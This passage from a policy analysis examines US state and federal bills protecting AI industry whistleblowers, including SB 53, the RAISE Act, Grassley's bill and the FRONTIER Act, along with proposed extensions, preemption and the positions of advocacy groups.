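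Whistleblower protection also had advocates outside the AI safety movement well before these bills. Google employees called for it in 2021, after the company fired the leaders of its Ethical AI team, which was better known for work on bias than on catastrophic risk. This history may have made the provisions look less like a project of people who fear human extinction.

### A familiar kind of law

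SB 1047 would have required courts and companies to work with several new ideas at once, including "critical harm", covered model derivatives and a board of frontier models. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, thought technology firms were frightened because "liability is alien to tech". Whistleblower protection is familiar to these firms, which already have to follow section 1102.5. California's Silenced No More Act also lets workers discuss discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

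But the familiar form of SB 53's rules didn't satisfy CalChamber, TechNet and the CCIA, the critics who knew employment law best. They thought the rules were unfamiliar enough to cause confusion.

It may have mattered more to open-source groups, which don't specialise in employment law. A lawyer at a software foundation who saw the word "whistleblower" could reasonably have assumed the bill wasn't about software. But no group has said this was its reason.

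### New York, Colorado and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act is the law most similar to SB 53. In September 2025, before the act became law, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill protected employees and contractors who blow the whistle. But the committee's footnote links to one print of the bill, amendment A, and legislators can remove a clause between prints, so the committee's description doesn't establish that the enacted law protects whistleblowers.

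A missing clause would matter less in New York than elsewhere, because the state's general whistleblower law already covers some dangers that aren't illegal. If New York's legislators did drop the clause, they may have thought it redundant, so its removal wouldn't show that anyone had opposed it.

The penalties in the committee's summary suggest why companies might ignore such a clause. A first breach of the RAISE Act's transparency rules could cost up to $10 million and a repeated one up to $30 million, while a breach of the whistleblower provisions cost $10,000. A company with a limited lobbying budget would naturally spend it on opposing the larger penalties.

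Colorado's HB25-1212 and Illinois's SB 315 could be better tests, depending on whether each bill protected AI whistleblowers, whether legislators removed the protection, and who asked them to. Without these facts, neither bill is evidence for or against any of the explanations. If an open-source group fought a bill that only protected whistleblowers, that would be strong evidence against the explanation based on release. If business associations got a whistleblower clause removed, that would only repeat what seems to have happened in California.

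### Too many bills

Legislators and advocates proposed dozens of AI bills in California in 2024, according to The Markup. A small nonprofit can't study them all, so it has to concentrate on those that threaten its members most, which in 2024 meant SB 1047.

The business associations' behaviour fits this explanation well. SB 1047 would have exposed their members to shutdown requirements and penalties of tens of millions of dollars, and its whistleblower clause seems to have been a minor concern. The associations criticised similar rules at length in 2025, when the bill contained less for them to oppose. Open-source groups may have the same priorities but fewer staff, in which case they might have addressed the whistleblower rules only if nothing else needed their attention.

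At least some of SB 1047's open-source critics probably noticed SB 53, though they may have looked at it briefly and moved on. It was Wiener's follow-up to SB 1047, which had caused one of the biggest arguments in AI policy, so the groups that fought the first bill had good reason to check the second. Mozilla and Hugging Face had also corresponded with him directly in 2024.

That possibility makes it hard to tell whether groups stayed quiet because they lacked time or because the bill didn't restrict the release of models. If a group skims a bill, sees no restriction on publishing models and turns to something else, both explanations apply. We can infer from its silence that the bill didn't look dangerous at a glance, but not whether the group would accept the whistleblower provisions after reading them closely.

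Critics had even less reason to read the federal bill closely, since most bills that sit in committee never become law. Grassley's request for unanimous consent in September 2026 didn't involve a hearing where outside groups could testify. Open-source groups have therefore never had to say publicly whether they would accept whistleblower protection at every AI company, including the smallest.

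## Would stronger protections keep this support?

Civil-liberties groups would probably accept most of the proposed extensions, and might prefer some of them to the current texts. Open-source developers would have more to worry about, especially criminal penalties at companies of every size and larger bills that combine whistleblower protection with rules on releasing models. These predictions are based on the groups' past positions, because the best-known organisations in both camps have no recorded view on the extensions.

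Some supporters already find the federal bill too weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said on *A Right to Warn*, a Lawfare podcast episode about the bill, that he could see no downside to it and that at most it "doesn't go far enough".

### The August 2026 proposals

On 20 August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues proposed three changes to the federal bill and to similar measures in Congress. One of those colleagues, Karl Koch, runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps AI employees raise concerns. A month earlier, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues had published draft wording for these changes and several others in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026).

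The August article starts with contracts. The federal bill would make agreements that block protected reports unenforceable, but companies could still use them, and the Government Accountability Office found in March 2026 that such agreements deter reporting anyway. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes imposing such an agreement a violation even if it never silences anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

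The draft wording would ban any agreement that staff could reasonably read as restricting protected reports. A company could probably comply by adding a sentence saying that employees may still go to managers, regulators and Congress. It could keep its trade-secret clauses, so few groups would have a reason to fight this change. SB 53 already has a similar ban for covered employees, and EFF's 2006 argument against AT&T is consistent with such a ban.

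Sayidali and colleagues also want to protect people who test AI systems without pay, such as academics and volunteer red-teamers. A company can't fire these testers, but it can suspend their accounts or sue them. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to cut someone off, but they worry that a company could use the same terms against a tester who finds something inconvenient. EFF would probably sympathise, since it has criticised trade-secret rules that leave security researchers exposed. Companies could reasonably object that someone trying to copy a model or extract dangerous information could claim to be a researcher, and that they might need to block that person within minutes.

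The last proposal, from Sayidali and colleagues, is to add one sentence to the bill saying that taking back equity counts as retaliation. Shares in a private AI company are hard to sell, and employees often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, which gives the company leverage over them.

Gitau and colleagues also propose including equity in double back pay. They cite self-reported figures showing median pay for an engineer at Anthropic of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If such an engineer spent two years out of work, double back pay would be about $2.2 million with equity and $1.0 to $1.2 million without it. Courts disagree about whether they can value unvested equity, so an engineer can't know in advance which figure applies.

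### Tougher penalties

The July amendments go much further than the August article. Under the amendments, a company that retaliated could face a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million per violation. A startup with no revenue would owe nothing under this formula.

The criminal penalties are a bigger problem for small developers. A manager who knowingly retaliated could go to prison for a year, or for five years if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. Protecting such reports is a main purpose of the bill, so the longer sentence could apply in many cases. Since the bill has no minimum company size, the founder of a five-person open-source startup could face prison for firing its safety engineer in retaliation. Gitau and colleagues expect the penalties to work mainly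 as a deterrent and seldom lead to prosecutions, but a founder might still worry about them.

They also propose that courts presume retaliation when a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company can show otherwise. California's SB 497 already has a similar presumption. The proposal could help someone like the OpenAI safety executive who lost her job weeks after objecting to a launch, if her objections qualified as protected reports. But it would strengthen the "layoff shield" complaint in *More on SB 53*, because an employee who expected to lose her job could report something first.

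Another amendment would protect foreign workers whose visas depend on their employer. They could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint was pending. The risk of losing a visa does deter these workers from reporting, but adding immigration to the bill could lose Republican votes.

### Contractors and all staff under state law

California could return to the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which let any employee of a covered developer report a catastrophic risk and protected contractors who worked on risk. The product engineer and the contract tester in the pathogen example could then warn the Attorney General, as the safety evaluator already can. LawAI and Luskin both criticise the present limits. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill to SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure and, in its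 view, still protects employers' legitimate interests.

CalChamber and its allies would probably object again, but they have left some room for compromise. In 2025 their coalition suggested a single category, "covered person", for employees and contractors. Gitau and colleagues propose the same term for the federal bill but define it more broadly, to include anyone a developer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. Staff at outside evaluation organisations would qualify even if the developer wasn't paying their employer.

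Congress has fixed a similar gap before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected whistleblowers at publicly traded companies, but the Labor Department read the law so narrowly that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Grassley and other senators complained, and Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. The Supreme Court later held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

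This extension wouldn't give anyone new access to trade secrets or model weights, because it protects people who already have access. It would also barely affect open-weight developers, since a model anyone can download isn't a non-public system. A tester on a classified project would still need a legal way to report, because the federal bill protects only lawful acts.

### A wider range of harms

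Critics of SB 53 want a lower harm threshold or none. At the federal level, Gitau and colleagues would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", so that a worker could report a substantial and specific danger without showing that the company had mishandled it. They argue that no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement, and that a company could defeat a claim by pointing to a superficial response.

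The deletion would help open-weight developers because courts would no longer have to decide whether publishing a model was an "appropriate" response to a danger. But it could also hurt them, because an engineer could report a planned release as soon as she had evidence of a danger, before the company had decided on safeguards. The business associations that called SB 53's wording subjective would presumably say the same of this version.

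Gitau and colleagues would also extend the federal bill to cover breaches of state AI laws and to protect workers who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal. A safety engineer could then refuse to upload a model's weights if she reasonably believed the release would break a law. Such cases would be rare while publishing weights is legal, but more common if a state restricted it.

Some state laws also cover small developers. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, so this amendment could lead to more federal claims against open-source startups. Under the amendment, state regulators would also receive more technical detail, so they would need rules for protecting trade secrets.

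### Going to the press or the public

Neither text protects a worker who goes to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure in three situations:

- the worker has already reported the matter and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time;
- she reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
- she reasonably believes that an ordinary report would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

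They admit that protecting employees who go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the US. They argue that it could replace heavier regulation, because companies could move quickly as long as employees were free to warn the public.

This extension is the one most likely to please digital-rights groups, which have spent years defending people who went to journalists, and the one companies would fight hardest. Bullock, who welcomed the federal bill, doubted that the law should protect even disclosures to private safety organisations.

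The proposal excludes classified information, so it wouldn't have helped Manning or Snowden, and it would offer little protection to an engineer on a secret military AI project. It has no similar exclusion for trade secrets or dangerous technical details. An employee who believed a model could help make a pathogen could warn a reporter without publishing the test results, which might be useful to an attacker. Publishing the model's weights to prove the point would be much worse. A narrower clause could protect the disclosure of only the information needed to explain the danger, and exclude weights altogether.

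Even then, the employee might win back her job and still lose a trade-secret lawsuit, because the 2016 immunity doesn't cover the press.

### Financial rewards

None of these proposals would pay workers for reporting. Gitau and colleagues come closest by suggesting that a whistleblower's equity could vest early, which they compare to the SEC's rewards.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. The same share of SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. A reward scheme would also pay nothing for reporting a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no penalty to share, and existing law already does little to protect people who give such warnings.

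Business groups that feared "abuse" of SB 53 would have a stronger case against rewards, because rewards might encourage employees to copy more confidential documents than they need. Legislators could reduce this risk by denying rewards to anyone who took model weights or mishandled classified files.

### An agency to receive reports

Under SB 53, an employee may report a serious danger to an official who lacks the expertise or the power to act. A specialist agency could solve this problem. The best-practice guide in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) includes requirements for agencies that receive reports. The EU's AI Office already has a whistleblowing channel for AI, which Ganz and Koch both advised on.

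Open-source critics of SB 1047 disliked its proposed state agency because the agency could change who the rules covered. They would have less to fear from an office that only received and investigated reports. But that office would hold sensitive reports from many companies, including descriptions of how someone might steal their model weights, so spies and criminals would have a strong reason to attack it. It would need tight security and staff with clearances to handle classified reports.

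### Whistleblower protection in a larger bill

A stalled proposal can pass Congress as part of a larger bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues called this route the proposal's best chance of a vote. Congress hadn't finished the bill by late November, and it is unclear whether the amendment remained in it.

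A larger bill can also drop or weaken the protections. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed outside auditors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, Section 113 would have banned retaliation against employees and independent contractors who reported a violation of federal AI law, with remedies including reinstatement and double back pay.

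This is narrower than Grassley's bill because it excludes dangers that break no law. An employee could report that her company had skipped a test its framework required, but not that it had followed its framework and was still about to release a dangerous model.

The sponsors then split up the draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven bills went through the House Science Committee in July, while the safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no ban on retaliation. The sponsors may have removed the ban because another committee usually handles employment law, but this is a guess.

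*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. This is slightly too strong, because any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. But the bill would require the Under Secretary to review only developers' reports, with no such requirement for the public's, and it would not protect an employee whose company found out she had used the channel.

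| | Grassley's bill | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans retaliation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protects reports of dangers that break no law | Yes | No | No |
| Displaces state AI laws | No | Yes, for three years | Yes, with no end date |
| SB 53's whistleblower chapter | Unaffected | Probably displaced | Probably survives in part |

The FRONTIER Act would also revive the argument over open models. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. The Secretary of Commerce could order the suspension of a frontier model's release if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would normally also cover fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on the model's outputs. It would bind the developer and people knowingly working with the developer, but probably not an unconnected person who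 had already downloaded the weights.

The FRONTIER Act would exempt smaller developers, since it covers only those that train models with more than 10^26 operations. But open-source groups opposed SB 1047 despite its high threshold. If Congress added Grassley's protections to the FRONTIER Act, these groups might oppose the bill even if they didn't object to the protections.

### What would preemption do to SB 53?

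For three years, the June draft would have displaced state laws that specifically target AI model development. The sponsors' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes this as "federalizing" SB 53 and argues that its whistleblower standards belong at the federal level. The draft preserved general labour laws, so California could have argued that its ban on retaliation regulates employment rather than AI. This argument would probably have failed, because SB 53's ban applies only to frontier developers.

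The safety evaluator in the pathogen example would then have lost SB 53's anonymous channel and her right to report a danger that broke no law. The engineer could still have used section 1102.5, a general law, to report breaches of the new federal rules, and the contractor would have gained protection for reporting them. After three years, SB 53 would normally have become enforceable again unless Congress had extended the preemption.

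The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, but it covers only outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover retaliation, so the evaluator could probably still report a catastrophic danger under SB 53. However, California's transparency rules would lose their force, and she would lose her right under SB 53 to report breaches of them. She and her colleagues could use section 1102.5 to report breaches of the federal versions, but employees in most other states might have no equivalent.

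The bill's wording adds some doubt about whether it covers SB 53, because it bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and SB 53 is already in force. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act names SB 53 as one of the laws the act targets.

### The argument over one national rule

In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors argue that a person's protection shouldn't depend on where they live, because companies build an AI model in one state and people use it in all fifty. They would let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules, and they presented the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to revisit the subject.

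They also made an argument aimed at open-source developers. The draft would have preempted AB 2013, so small developers would not have had to produce the training-data summaries that law requires. It would also have offered security grants to maintainers of critical open-source software. Some open-source groups might therefore want preemption even if AI safety groups oppose it.

Civil-society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups all criticised the June draft's preemption, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Some conservatives also objected, including Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

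ARI's main complaint about the FRONTIER Act is that it would displace state laws immediately, while the auditing market meant to replace them would take years to develop. ARI also fears that courts might apply the preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers.

Whistleblower advocates had made a related argument before either bill existed. In December 2025, Transparency International U.S. (2025) published a coalition letter warning that preemption would remove state AI safety standards. Without those standards, employees would have fewer violations to report, so a ban on retaliation would protect them less often.

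According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November 2026 so that it would override only weaker state laws. States could then keep stricter rules, which would answer much of the criticism, but Obernolte hadn't agreed to the change.

### Has the agreement spread to other measures?

There is no evidence that agreeing on whistleblowers has led AI safety, open-source and civil-liberties groups to work together on audits or liability. There is slightly better evidence that it has done so on incident reporting. Oakland Privacy and two other privacy groups were listed with AI safety groups as supporters of SB 53 in September 2025, when the bill included incident reporting. But Oakland Privacy had also been willing to support SB 1047 with amendments, so agreement on whistleblowers may not explain its support for SB 53.

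The shared criticism of preemption isn't good evidence of cooperation either. Groups can oppose the same clause separately and for different reasons.

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September 2026 that disclosure and third-party auditing were drawing support from both large AI developers and safety advocates. That agreement would be important, but it doesn't include open-source or civil-liberties groups. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting and AI liability rules, but there is no sign that the whistleblower coalition was involved.

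These groups would find it hardest to agree on liability, given the fight over SB 1047 and EFF's defence of Section 230. A ban on retaliation avoids both disputes because it makes an employer liable only for how it treats its own workers.
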